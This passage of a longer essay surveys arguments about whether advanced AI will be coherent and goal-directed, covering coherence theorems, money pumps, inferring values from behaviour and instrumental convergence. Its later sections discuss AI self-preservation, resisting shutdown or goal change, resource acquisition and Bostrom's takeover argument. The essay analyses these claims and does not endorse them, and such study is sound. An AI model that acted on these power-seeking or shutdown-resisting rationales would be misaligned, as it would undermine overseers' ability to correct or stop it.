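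Shah replied that the test is too broad. Many people without technical training predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptops are trying to do something, but they have no reason to fear that their laptops will take over the world. Someone else answered that mice also pass the test, and that a sensible definition should allow for harmless goal-directed things. On this view, a system is more dangerous when the best way to predict it is to treat it as a more powerful optimiser.

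That seems a reasonable answer to the laptop example, but the test is still little help in forecasting, because someone has to know how a system behaves, or how it works, before they can tell which model predicts it best. Fernandez expected that most systems more intelligent than us would be best modelled as expected utility maximisers, or something close to them, but he deferred the argument.

### Coherence as a pressure

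Grace objected that Shah had asked about logical implication when probability is what matters. Coherence might make some kinds of behaviour much more likely without making any kind impossible. She also argued that whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on whether an observer can invent a utility function that fits its behaviour.

Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership offered. Under Shah's construction, these choices can still count as rational, since the program might have wanted exactly that sequence of purchases. But suppose it wants the user to have a good membership and to have money, and weighs these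 wants differently each time it compares two offers. Then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

Grace describes three ways this reason could take effect. The agent might reform itself, its makers might fix it or select a better version, or coherent agents might outcompete it. She expects that reform would usually leave an agent much as it was but less conflicted. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to start valuing one particular sequence of red and blue balls, or something unrelated to balls. An agent that no longer works against itself also gets more done, just as a car gets farther when two drivers with different destinations stop taking turns at the wheel. So Grace thinks that agents will generally become more goal-directed as they become more coherent.

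Grace is cautious about the strength of this pressure. Humans still make the inconsistent choices described by the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary page written mainly by Grace, gives four conditions for the pressure to change an agent from within. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if it lies in a relation among all its preferences. The likely losses must be large enough to matter. The possibility of loss must motivate the agent to become coherent, though the agent could instead conclude that losing the money was fine because it approved of each trade. Finally, the agent must be able to alter its own preferences. According to the summary, the pressure may often be too weak to matter.

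Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, thought that Grace had skipped the hardest question, which is what preferences are. If they are just patterns in what an agent does, then Shah's construction applies again. If they are something inside the agent, Ngo thought that nobody could yet explain what. He compared utility to health points in video games. You could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage. But a surgeon trying to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about how livers work.

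Ngo is right that there is no agreed way to find an AI's preferences inside it. Grace had anticipated part of this problem and responded with an example of two parked cars. The couple in one car are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other are stuck because one wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both cars are still, but most people would expect the second to drive off eventually. This shows that inner conflict can be real and can matter for prediction even when it doesn't show in behaviour, though the example gives no way to recognise such a conflict in a neural network.

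Shah replied that Grace had mistaken his target, which was the earlier step from "this system is very intelligent" to "this system cares about something". He did not dispute that an agent with weak or muddled goals has some reason to become an agent with strong ones. But he thought an expert system (a program that answers questions from a large store of rules) might become superintelligent without caring about anything, and he doubted that the language model GPT-3 cared about anything either. Grace largely agreed. She came to think that agents are goal-directed to different degrees and that some force makes them more so, though probably not those with no goals at all. Neither claimed to know how strong that force is. If they are right, a forecaster should ask whether a system has anything like goals before expecting coherence to sharpen them.

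### Is there a theorem about exploitation?

Both sides had mostly accepted that an agent must either act like an expected utility maximiser or be open to exploitation. In February 2023, Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, denied this in *There are no coherence theorems*. He argued that AI safety writers had cited several theorems for this claim over about fifteen years and that none of them establishes it, though he didn't question the mathematics.

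The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem only connects the axioms with the existence of a utility function, and has nothing to do with exploitation. Dutch book arguments concern sets of bets that lose money whatever happens, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. For example, someone who gives heads a 60 percent chance and tails a 70 percent chance would value a promise of 0.8 apples if heads and 0.8 apples if tails at 1.04 apples. They would trade a whole apple for it and get back only 0.8 either way. Yudkowsky thought the real argument for expected utility was Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. That theorem concerns dominated strategies, but as Thornley points out, it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

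Money pump arguments might fill this gap, but a critic can reject their premises. Thornley concentrates on the money pump for completeness. Completeness needs a defence even though an agent that has to choose between two things will choose one of them, because there are two ways to have no preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot once it contains an extra dollar. Someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

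### An agent with gaps that escapes the pump

Suppose an agent owns the egg and $10. It prefers this to the egg and $9, but it has no preference between either of these and the album. No utility function describes this agent, because the function would have to give the album the same number as both egg options, and those need different numbers since the agent prefers one to the other.

Suppose the agent has the egg and $10, and a trader offers it the album in exchange for both. The agent has no preference, so it may agree. The trader then offers the egg and $9 for the album, and the agent may agree again for the same reason. If it accepts both trades, it has lost a dollar and gained nothing.

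But the agent doesn't have to accept both swaps. Thornley proposes that it follow a rule of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After the first swap it has given up the egg and $10, so it refuses the egg and $9 and keeps the album. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred the egg and $9 to the album. It also doesn't end up with something worse than what it started with, since it doesn't prefer the egg and $10 to the album.

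Thornley argues that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. The rule could do so only if it forbade an option for being worse than something the agent passed up earlier, and the only alternative was worse still. By transitivity, that alternative would also be worse than what the agent passed up. Every option ahead would then have been worse than what the agent already had, and an agent that foresaw this would never have made the first trade.

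A participant in the discussion found a flaw in the rule. Suppose the agent gives up a safe prize for a lottery that is clearly better on average, and the lottery turns out badly. Someone then offers the agent a slightly worse version of the safe prize, which is still better than what it won. Under the rule, the agent must refuse, which is silly. Thornley agreed, and limited the rule to cases in which the agent has not learned the result of any gamble since it gave up the earlier option.

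### Objections in the discussion

Several readers thought it perverse for the title to deny that there are coherence theorems, since the theorems exist and have something to do with consistency. Thornley replied that people could use the phrase however they liked, but that the particular claim about exploitation remained unproved. He seems to be right about this, and the title mattered less than how capable agents with gaps in their preferences would behave.

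Since the agent has no preference between the two goods, one critic proposed swapping them in whichever direction helped the pump, and expected the agent not to object. But under Thornley's rule, an agent without a preference is free to refuse a swap as well as accept it. The critic then asked for an example of a powerful agent that steers the future and wastes nothing, but isn't an expected utility maximiser. He wanted to know what such an agent actually does, and compared Thornley's case to pointing at a rock and observing that nobody can exploit it. Thornley replied that a rock counts as indifferent between everything, so its preferences are complete. He added that his agent can be as powerful as anyone likes, but he gave only an abstract case. Other readers said that humans have gaps in their preferences, and that a machine might leave some comparisons unsettled because settling them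 takes too much computation.

Charlie Steiner, another participant, thought the agent's memory undermined the example, because decision theory describes what agents do, and an agent that sticks to its past choices will look more and more as though it has complete preferences. In the egg example, once the agent has taken the album, it will refuse the egg and $9, just like an agent that preferred the album all along. Someone replied that it might still have no preference between the album and the egg with $11, and that its choices might take a very long time to fill every gap, or might never do so. Both sides are partly right. The agent does become more predictable, but what it will do depends on the order in which it was offered the options, and a forecaster who doesn't know its goals probably doesn't know that order either.

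Steiner's point led another commenter to say that an agent is coherent as long as its behaviour fits some utility function. Thornley replied that this brings back Shah's problem. An agent that keeps paying to trade vanilla for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla is wasting money if it cares about flavours, but not if it cares about sequences of trades. So we can't predict that it will stop without saying which it cares about.

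Thornley had more trouble with transitivity. The three-penny pump shows only that an agent with circular preferences can lose money. An agent can break transitivity without having circular preferences if it prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. A commenter tried to pump this agent by letting it choose C over A, then charging it a penny to move from C to B and another to move from B to A. Thornley answered that an agent that foresees these trades will take A at once, because choosing C would leave it with A and two pennies less. The commenter then charged a penny for taking A at the start. The agent pays, because losing one penny is better than losing two, although it might have taken C if no further trades were on offer. In effect, the agent pays a penny to avoid having more options. Thornley called this behaviour weird and was inclined to call it irrational, but pointed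 out that the agent never ends up with something worse than it could have had.

Thornley's defence of these agents depends on their knowing which trades are coming, and he later became less confident that this is a fair assumption about real AI systems. Without it, he said, there may be some reason after all to expect advanced AI to have transitive preferences. He added that other considerations count against expecting this, and referred readers to work then in progress by Adam Bales, who wrote *Will AI avoid exploitation?* and took a somewhat different view of money pumps.

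### Gustafsson's money pumps

In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives a money pump for each of the four axioms. His pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete, so these three also depend on his argument for completeness. That argument uses a pump in which, he claims, the agent's preferences compel it to lose at every step.

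He reaches it by asking where the agent in a case like the egg example goes wrong. He argues that the second swap, the album for the egg and $9, can't be irrational, because the agent doesn't prefer the album and options it can no longer reach shouldn't count. But making both swaps is irrational. If a series of choices is irrational, at least one choice in it must be, so the mistake has to be the first swap. Gustafsson concludes that an agent must keep what it has whenever giving it up would lead to a choice between a worse version of it and something incomparable. He then builds a pump that agents with gaps can't escape if they follow this requirement.

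Thornley rejects the step about options that the agent can no longer reach, because an AI might remember what it gave up and let that affect its choice. He also notes that Gustafsson wants to know what rationality requires, while a forecaster wants to know what an AI will do. An AI that follows Thornley's rule won't lose money even if philosophers decide that the rule is irrational. A commenter doubted the requirement itself. It would require someone who can't choose between apples and bananas to take a banana now rather than face a later choice between an apple and a slightly worse banana, even though she could take the apple then.

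On balance, Thornley's argument succeeds against the claim that every agent must maximise expected utility or lose out. It does much less to show that advanced AIs will have important gaps in their preferences. One participant suggested a weaker result that might still hold, and Thornley said it roughly matches a theorem already in the literature. Under this result, an agent with gaps would act as if it had a set of utility functions, and would strictly prefer one option to another only when every function ranks it higher. When the functions rank the options differently, the agent could choose either.

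### What is left when the goal is unknown

Suppose an agent strictly prefers one option to the other in every pair, and a forecaster knows only that these preferences are transitive. With three options there are three pairs and eight possible patterns of preference. Six are rankings, and the other two are cycles, which transitivity rules out. With ten options there are about 35 trillion patterns and only 3.6 million rankings, so transitivity rules out all but about one pattern in ten million.

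But the forecaster still can't predict the agent's first choice. For any two options, each is ranked higher in half of the possible rankings. A ranking with human extinction at the top is as consistent as one with it at the bottom. Independence and continuity don't help, because every ranking of the outcomes fits some utility function.

A forecaster can use consistency to predict an agent's choices only after seeing some of them. If the agent chooses A over B and B over C, it should choose A over C. If it chooses a certain $1 million over a 90 percent chance of $5 million, it should also choose a 50 percent chance of $1 million over a 45 percent chance of $5 million. These predictions assume that the agent distinguishes the same outcomes as the forecaster. If it also cares how it came to have A, or about the exact sequence of offers, it can choose C over A and still be consistent.

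## What an observer can infer and predict

Forecasters can sometimes make predictions about an agent before they have seen any of its choices. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too poor a player to tell the two apart by their moves. His guess at the next move would be the best move he could find himself, whoever was playing. But he expects Kasparov to win, and that prediction could turn out to be false.

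His more everyday example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict the friend's turns, but he is sure they will reach the airport, and he would be just as sure if they had started somewhere else. He only has to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough and knows the city. A commenter thought there was nothing mysterious about this. Nobody can say when a thermostat set to 20°C will turn on the heating, because that depends on the weather and the number of people in the room, but anyone can predict the temperature.

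Arbital's entry *Vingean uncertainty* describes how, as a program becomes better than us at something, we become less sure of its exact actions and more sure of the outcome. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's exact moves could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves.

Suppose an observer assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves, and a program called RandomBlue picks its moves at random using those probabilities. The observer's predictions for any single turn are the same for both programs, but the observer expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move that seemed unlikely, the move is probably better than the observer realized, while an unlikely move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The observer is confident in Deep Blue because they know what it is trying to achieve, which the probabilities for single moves leave out.

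### When the goal is unknown

Now suppose the driver is a stranger who is equally likely to be heading for any of ten places. If the driver never gets lost, the passenger should give each place a 10 percent chance of being where they end up. If the driver gets lost half the time, the chance is 5 percent each. So a passenger who learns that the driver is excellent knows they will probably reach the driver's destination, but still can't predict which of the ten places it is.

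A chess player's skill helps an observer predict the result only if the observer has some idea of which result the player wants. If Kasparov wanted to lose, perhaps to please a child, his skill would help him lose without making it look deliberate. An observer who thinks Kasparov is as likely to want to lose as to win therefore can't use his skill to predict the result. Surprising moves are also harder to interpret when the goal is unknown. If a strong player is known to want to win, a strange move suggests a clever plan, but otherwise it may only mean that the observer guessed the wrong goal.

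An observer can still learn some things about an agent whose values are unknown. Arbital gives the example of finding a giant alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. We might work out that the cables carry power efficiently, and that highly intelligent beings designed them, without knowing what the power was for. If an agent's past actions share a simple effect, the agent may be aiming at it, and we could expect its future actions to have that effect too. Both inferences need evidence of what the agent has already done or built, which forecasters don't have for a machine that doesn't exist yet.

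### Yampolskiy's unpredictability argument

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof that people cannot "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions of a system smarter than they are, even if they know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, they could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. Yampolskiy repeated the proof in *On Controllability of AI* (2020).

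The proof goes rather quickly from predicting an agent's decisions to being as smart as that agent. Any adult can predict a perfect player's moves in noughts and crosses, because the game is simple enough for people to know the best play. A beginner at chess can often see that a grandmaster will take back a captured queen. People can also use tools to make predictions, so Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the claim to predictions made without a machine's help. The proof shows at most that an unaided person could not predict *every* decision of a superintelligence.

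Yampolskiy accepts most of this. He says that predictions better than chance remain possible, and that people can typically predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps. Deep Blue's developers could not predict each move, but they could predict that it would try to win. Because he allows the observer to know the goal, his argument establishes only that we lose the ability to predict an AI's steps, not the ability to predict the outcome.

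The two kinds of ignorance also have different causes. Yampolskiy suggests that an agent's actions will surprise us roughly in proportion to how much smarter it is than we are. But a passenger who doesn't know the destination can't predict where the car will end up, however skilled the driver is. A forecaster who doesn't know an AI's values would have the same problem even if the AI were no smarter than a person, and being smarter would not solve it.

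### Imagining oneself in its place

In his proof, Yampolskiy treats predicting a decision as making it oneself. People often predict each other this way. For example, two travellers arrive at the airport half an hour late. One learns that her plane left on time, and the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Most people see immediately that the second traveller will be more upset. They can imagine being each traveller and notice how they would feel, so they don't need a theory of regret.

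Philosophers call this simulation, and contrast it with predicting from a theory, as astronomers do with eclipses. Simulation gives detailed predictions with little effort because the predictor uses their own mind as the model. But it relies on the other mind working in much the same way, so that the predictor can adjust a few beliefs and wants slightly, leave everything else unchanged, and be about right. An AI might find a near miss no worse than any other failure, or have no reaction to failure that resembles being upset. The predictor would still get an answer, and it would feel as convincing as the answer about the travellers.

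Simulation still works for problems whose answer doesn't depend on who is solving them. A person can predict what a calculator will show by doing the sum, though the calculator works nothing like a brain. Someone who knows that an AI wants to cross a city quickly can find the fastest route they can and expect the AI to take that route or a better one. But people can't find out what the AI wants by asking what they would want in its place, and they can't assume it will make the same mistakes they would. For both, they need a theory. The usual candidate is rational choice theory, which can't predict anything without a utility function.

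### The intentional stance and charity

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting the intentional stance. The observer assumes that a system is rational, works out what it ought to believe, given what it can perceive, and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will do whatever best satisfies those wants given those beliefs. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss some of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "it switches on when the room is cold" and "it tries to keep the room at 20°C" are about equally simple. The neural network that chose moves in the Go program AlphaGo is a clear case for the intentional stance, for the same reason as the chess program in Fernandez's test.

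Another American philosopher, Donald Davidson, asked how anyone could understand a speaker of a completely unknown language without knowing what the speaker believes or what the words mean. His answer was the principle of charity, which says that the interpreter has to assume that most of what the speaker believes is true and consistent. Actions raise the same difficulty. If a man takes an umbrella, we conclude that he expects rain, but only by assuming that he wants to stay dry and that his action fits his wants. He might instead want to get wet and believe that umbrellas attract water. Davidson thought that if no interpretation made a creature's beliefs largely consistent and true, we would have no reason to say it had beliefs at all.

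If these philosophers are right, nobody could discover an AI that had beliefs and desires but was thoroughly irrational, because we would have no grounds for attributing beliefs or desires to it. To that extent, rationality is a condition of interpreting a system, and predicting that an AI will have goals already implies that it will pursue them fairly sensibly. Whether a particular system can be interpreted this way is still a matter of fact, and the twitching robot can't be.

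The condition is also weak. Ordinary people are rational enough to be interpreted, even though they make the inconsistent choices described by the Allais paradox. So charity doesn't support the stronger claims that an advanced AI will have consistent preferences or plan better than humans do.

Davidson thought an interpreter would also expect people to want things that seem worth wanting. That expectation is sensible with humans, but an interpreter who applied it to an AI would rule out a paperclip maximiser before looking at any evidence. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the interpreter should be charitable about the AI's reasoning and much less charitable about its values. Many interpretations will then fit the same behaviour.

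Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that, on Dennett's view, several interpretations of a system can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a model fits the system, not an objective property of the system. This may be acceptable for explaining what a system has done, but it is a problem for predicting what it will do, because two interpretations that agree about all past behaviour can disagree about future behaviour.

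### Separating values from rationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalised this problem for inverse reinforcement learning in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program uses a person's actions to estimate the reward function they are trying to maximise. A reward function gives a score to each action in each situation. Most such programs assume that people choose the best action, or usually do. But people are irrational in systematic ways, so the program has to work out how they plan as well as what they value.

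An agent's policy π specifies its action in every situation, and its planner p turns a reward function R into a policy. An explanation of the agent is a pair (p, R), and it fits the evidence if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that makes the pair fit. The proof uses a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.

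Suppose a shop robot always returns the extra money when a customer overpays and always hands in lost wallets. Using Shah's construction again, let R be 1 for what the robot does and 0 for the alternative. The last column reverses the sign of R.

| Situation | Action | R | −R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer overpays | Returns the money (observed) | 1 | −1 |
| Customer overpays | Keeps the money | 0 | 0 |
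| Robot finds a wallet | Hands it in (observed) | 1 | −1 |
| Robot finds a wallet | Keeps it | 0 | 0 |

A perfect maximiser of R picks the action with the higher score in each situation, so it returns the money and hands in the wallet. A robot that values −R but always picks the action with the lower score does the same. So does a robot that scores every action 0 and follows the fixed rule "return overpayments and hand in wallets". A robot that behaves this way might therefore value honesty and plan perfectly, hate honesty and plan as badly as possible, or have no values.

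Watching the robot for longer won't settle the matter, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows its whole policy and can predict every action.

For a flawless machine that never changes, there seems to be no real difference between minimising −R and maximising R, and a forecaster loses nothing by treating them as the same. The difference matters if engineers improve the robot's planning, or if the robot corrects its own mistakes, as Grace expects incoherent agents to do. It will stay honest if it valued honesty all along, but start stealing if it was honest only because it planned badly. What counts as a mistake depends on which pair is correct. The difference also matters to anyone who wants to help the robot. If the robot values −R and a helper maximises R for it, the robot gets −2 across the two situations when it could have had 0.

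### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists face endless theories that fit their data and usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference isn't enough to pick out the sensible explanation, even if the perverse ones seem contrived. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function.

Suppose the shortest program for an agent's policy is 10,000 bits long. Any program that describes a pair (p, R) can generate the policy if we add a short instruction to apply p to R. If that instruction takes 100 bits, every pair takes at least 9,900 bits to describe, because a shorter description would give a program for the policy of under 10,000 bits. A pair in which the agent has no values and just follows its policy takes the 10,000 bits for the policy and perhaps another 100, for a total of 10,100. The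 explanation with no values is therefore close to the simplest possible. The same is true of the pairs in the table that use R and −R.

A sensible explanation can also be reversed. Given any pair (p, R), one can negate the reward function and have the planner negate it again before using it. The new pair produces the same behaviour and is hardly any longer, so an observer can't use simplicity to tell an agent's values from their exact opposite.

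Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complex than the empty ones. A good account of a human has to say how much each bias affects each decision. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about which choices are irrational also vary between cultures and individuals, which suggests that behaviour alone doesn't determine them. The whole argument also depends on the programming language used to measure an explanation's length, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation was a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that ordinary languages have short instructions for operations such as reversing a sign, which seems safe.

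People nevertheless judge each other's values all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about what others are likely to want and which choices are reasonable. They think that a few such assumptions, combined with enough data, might let a program infer the rest.

An observer can fill the gap by assuming that the agent is rational. This rules out the robot that hates honesty and always defeats itself, so the observer can infer the agent's values from its behaviour. But the observer can't then use those values to show that the agent is rational, having already assumed it.

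### Changing the circumstances and looking inside

An observer who can experiment on an agent can learn more than one who only watches. For example, the observer could leave a handbag where the shop robot will find it. A robot that learned a rule about wallets may ignore the handbag, while a robot that wants people to get their property back will return it. Such a test can rule out short rules, but not every fixed rule, because a long enough rule could mention handbags. It also can't rule out the robot with two minus signs. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, note that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent sees everything, acts optimally and generalises perfectly, and the observer can design its environment. They think these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents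 based on language models.

The researchers' own experiments used GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, which had to reach a marked goal on a grid of squares. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to its performance, so it wasn't relying on a habit such as turning right. In another version, a locked door blocked the way, and the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. From these runs alone, an observer couldn't tell whether getting the key was a goal in itself or only a means of opening the door. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wasted moves went towards it. So the model mostly treated the key as a means, but the key still attracted it somewhat. The researchers suspect that it had learned from its training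 text that keys mean progress in games.

Arghal and colleagues also trained a small classifier to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity, and it labelled roughly 70 percent of the squares correctly. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been optimal on this reconstructed map. This suggests that the model often pursued the right goal with a mistaken picture of where things were, a possibility that behaviour alone would not reveal. However, some agreement would occur by chance, because two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal on an open grid. The researchers also couldn't reliably change the model's moves by editing its activity in one place, so they have not shown that the model uses the map to choose its moves.

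Knowing how a system was designed can be more decisive. Deep Blue's programmers wrote the procedure that searched for good positions, so they knew before it played a game that it would try to win. Nobody writes such a procedure for a trained neural network, and finding an equivalent inside one may be difficult. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's internal weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can implement the same goal in so many ways that the goal leaves no common signature. The test was hard, though, because it compared the raw weights of separately trained networks. Arghal and colleagues had more success studying the activity of a single network while controlling its surroundings.

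### Tests of agency

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation that compares two kinds of explanation. A device follows a rule that links what it observes to what it does next, while an agent acts to achieve a goal. If the observer starts out thinking that the two are equally likely, then after seeing some behaviour,

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

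One test of this used a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. A device would choose its next move based on what was in front of it and its last move, which allows about 10¹⁴ different rules. An agent would head for one of the balloons, with some rate of error. When the triangle ran in circles or followed the walls, the calculation strongly favoured a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. A system can also be inefficient and still clearly have a goal. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, counted as an agent because a simple rule was unlikely to get it there at all.

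The observer supplies the list of goals, which is a weakness. The list had only four, so a triangle whose goal was to sit in an empty corner might have looked like a device. The observer also supplies the planning method, except for its error rate, and this is how the calculation avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well a given utility function predicts an agent's behaviour. So that imperfect agents can also count as goal-directed, they model each level of success an agent could have with that utility function. Each model is the most random behaviour that achieves that level, which keeps other assumptions to a minimum. The score depends on how closely the best of these models predicts what the agent does. A mouse that wanders at random through a maze gets the minimum score for wanting cheese, and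 one that always takes the single best route gets the maximum.

Rajcic and Søgaard consider a mouse that heads for a piece of cheese in a maze. It might want this piece of cheese, any food, or just something yellow, and it would take the same route in each case. A researcher can distinguish these goals by changing what is in the maze, but only after thinking of them. Adding a second mouse makes the first one's goal harder to infer. If the first mouse moves away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell or it may be bluffing, and the calculation needed to tell which can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching how agents behave in realistic simulations without first assigning them goals.

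Newer tests look more broadly for signs of purpose in AI systems. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes one by Chiappetta and Mahari, the Functional Intentionality Test, which scores a system on whether it keeps a stable goal when its instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to redirect it, and on whether its reasoning is consistent. A high score would be a good reason to expect the system to keep pursuing the goal it showed in the test, but a weaker reason to think this was its final goal, since the system might be pursuing it only as a means to another.

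## What can be predicted when any goal is possible

Without test results or any knowledge of an AI's goals, a forecaster can still use instrumental convergence, the idea that some means serve nearly every final goal. Omohundro and Bostrom both expected a rational AI, whatever its final goals, to try to survive, stop anyone from changing those goals, improve its abilities and acquire resources. Bostrom also expected it to seek better technology.

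For example, a machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate no more of them if someone destroys it or changes its goal to writing poetry. It will calculate them faster with a better processor and more electricity. The same reasoning applies to a machine that makes paperclips. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom built on this reasoning to sketch an argument that the default outcome of creating a superintelligent machine is an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

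### Useful to have and rational to pursue

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow splits this claim into two parts. The first is that survival, resources and the rest would be useful to an agent that had them. The second is that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. A billion dollars would help Gallow get many things he wants, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much time and he would probably fail.

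Suppose a woman's present life is worth 50 to her, and the same life with a fortune would be worth 90. Getting rich takes years of dull work, which she counts as a loss of 15, and the attempt succeeds one time in ten. Her expected gain from the fortune is 4, which is less than the loss from the work, so she doesn't try, although the fortune would be very useful.

Some people suggested to Gallow that a superintelligence would face much smaller downsides in getting such things. He answered that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the downsides small already assumes something about its desires. He is right about that, but ability can also raise the chance of success, whatever an agent wants. If the woman were able enough to succeed nine times in ten, her expected gain would be 36, and she would try. The 15 still depends on how much she minds the work, and nobody can work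 that out from her ability.

It is easy to invent goals that don't favour the usual means. An agent that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to gather resources first, because that would delay the milk. Gallow also imagines an agent facing two buttons, each of which makes whoever presses it want only to press the other. If the agent now wants to press the left button as often as possible, it does best to let its goal change back and forth. Omohundro and Bostrom were talking about most goals, so these cases don't refute them, but they raise the question of how to count goals.

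### The random-goal model

A forecaster who knows nothing about an agent's values can treat its utility function as randomly drawn, even though the agent itself knows exactly what it wants. This random-goal model needs a probability distribution over utility functions, and Gallow chooses one meant to favour no goal. Every outcome has the same average utility, and its utility is as likely to be above that average by a given amount as below it by the same amount. Learning how much the agent values one outcome reveals nothing about how much it values another.

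Suppose the agent can bring about any one of n outcomes with certainty, and that all the utilities come from the same distribution. Each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so the forecaster should expect it to choose each with probability 1/n. A forecaster who thought the agent chose uniformly at random would make the same prediction, so assuming the agent is rational doesn't help here. The predictions differ only if the agent faces the same choice again, because a rational agent will choose the same outcome as before.

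Adding risk doesn't make the agent's preferences much easier to predict. Gallow proves that in any one-off decision, however complicated, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of two options to the other. This is because every utility function has a mirror image, in which an outcome that was above average is equally far below it, and vice versa. The mirror image reverses every preference, and in Gallow's model the two functions are equally likely.

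This result has less bearing on Bostrom's claim than it might seem to. Survival and resources are supposed to help an agent with later choices, and no later choices follow a one-off decision, so a fair test of the claim needs at least two steps.

### Two doors

Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors. The first leads to outcome A. The second leads to a room where the agent can choose B, C or D. The utility of each outcome is drawn independently, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.

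The agent foresees its later choice, so it compares A with the best of B, C and D. Each of the four is equally likely to be its favourite, and three of them are behind the second door, so the agent takes that door with probability 3/4. An agent that picked doors at random would take it with probability 1/2. Knowing that the agent is rational therefore helps a forecaster predict its choice here, even if the forecaster has no idea what the outcomes are.

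Now suppose the second door opens only half the time, and an agent that finds it locked gets a fifth outcome, E. Because A's utility is uniform, the chance that A is worth less than some number x is just x. The probability that the agent tries the second door is therefore the average expected utility of trying it. The best of three uniform draws averages 3/4, and a single draw averages 1/2, so

P(second door) = 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/8.

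Finally, suppose the door always opens but the agent always values B, C and D alike, perhaps because they are three nearly identical shades of grey paint. Being able to choose among them is then worth no more than getting one of them, and the probability falls to 1/2. Some variations follow from the same arithmetic:

| What the second door offers | Chance that the agent takes it |
|---|---|
| A choice among three outcomes | 3/4 |
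| A choice among nine | 9/10 |
| Three, but the door opens half the time | 5/8 |
| Nine, but the door opens half the time | 7/10 |
| Three, after paying a cost of 0.25 | just over 1/2 |
| Three that the agent always values alike | 1/2 |

One argument holds that an AI with unknown goals will probably resist shutdown because staying on leaves it more options. The argument is strongest when staying on gives the agent many more options, the agent is likely to reach them and gives up little to do so, and the options differ in ways that matter to it.

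### The theorem on optimal policies

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). The philosopher David Thorstad gives a simplified account of it in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). In his account, the world has a finite number of states, and in each state the agent picks an action that takes it to another state or keeps it where it is. Each state has a reward. The agent adds up its rewards over time, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, and always follows a policy that maximizes the total.

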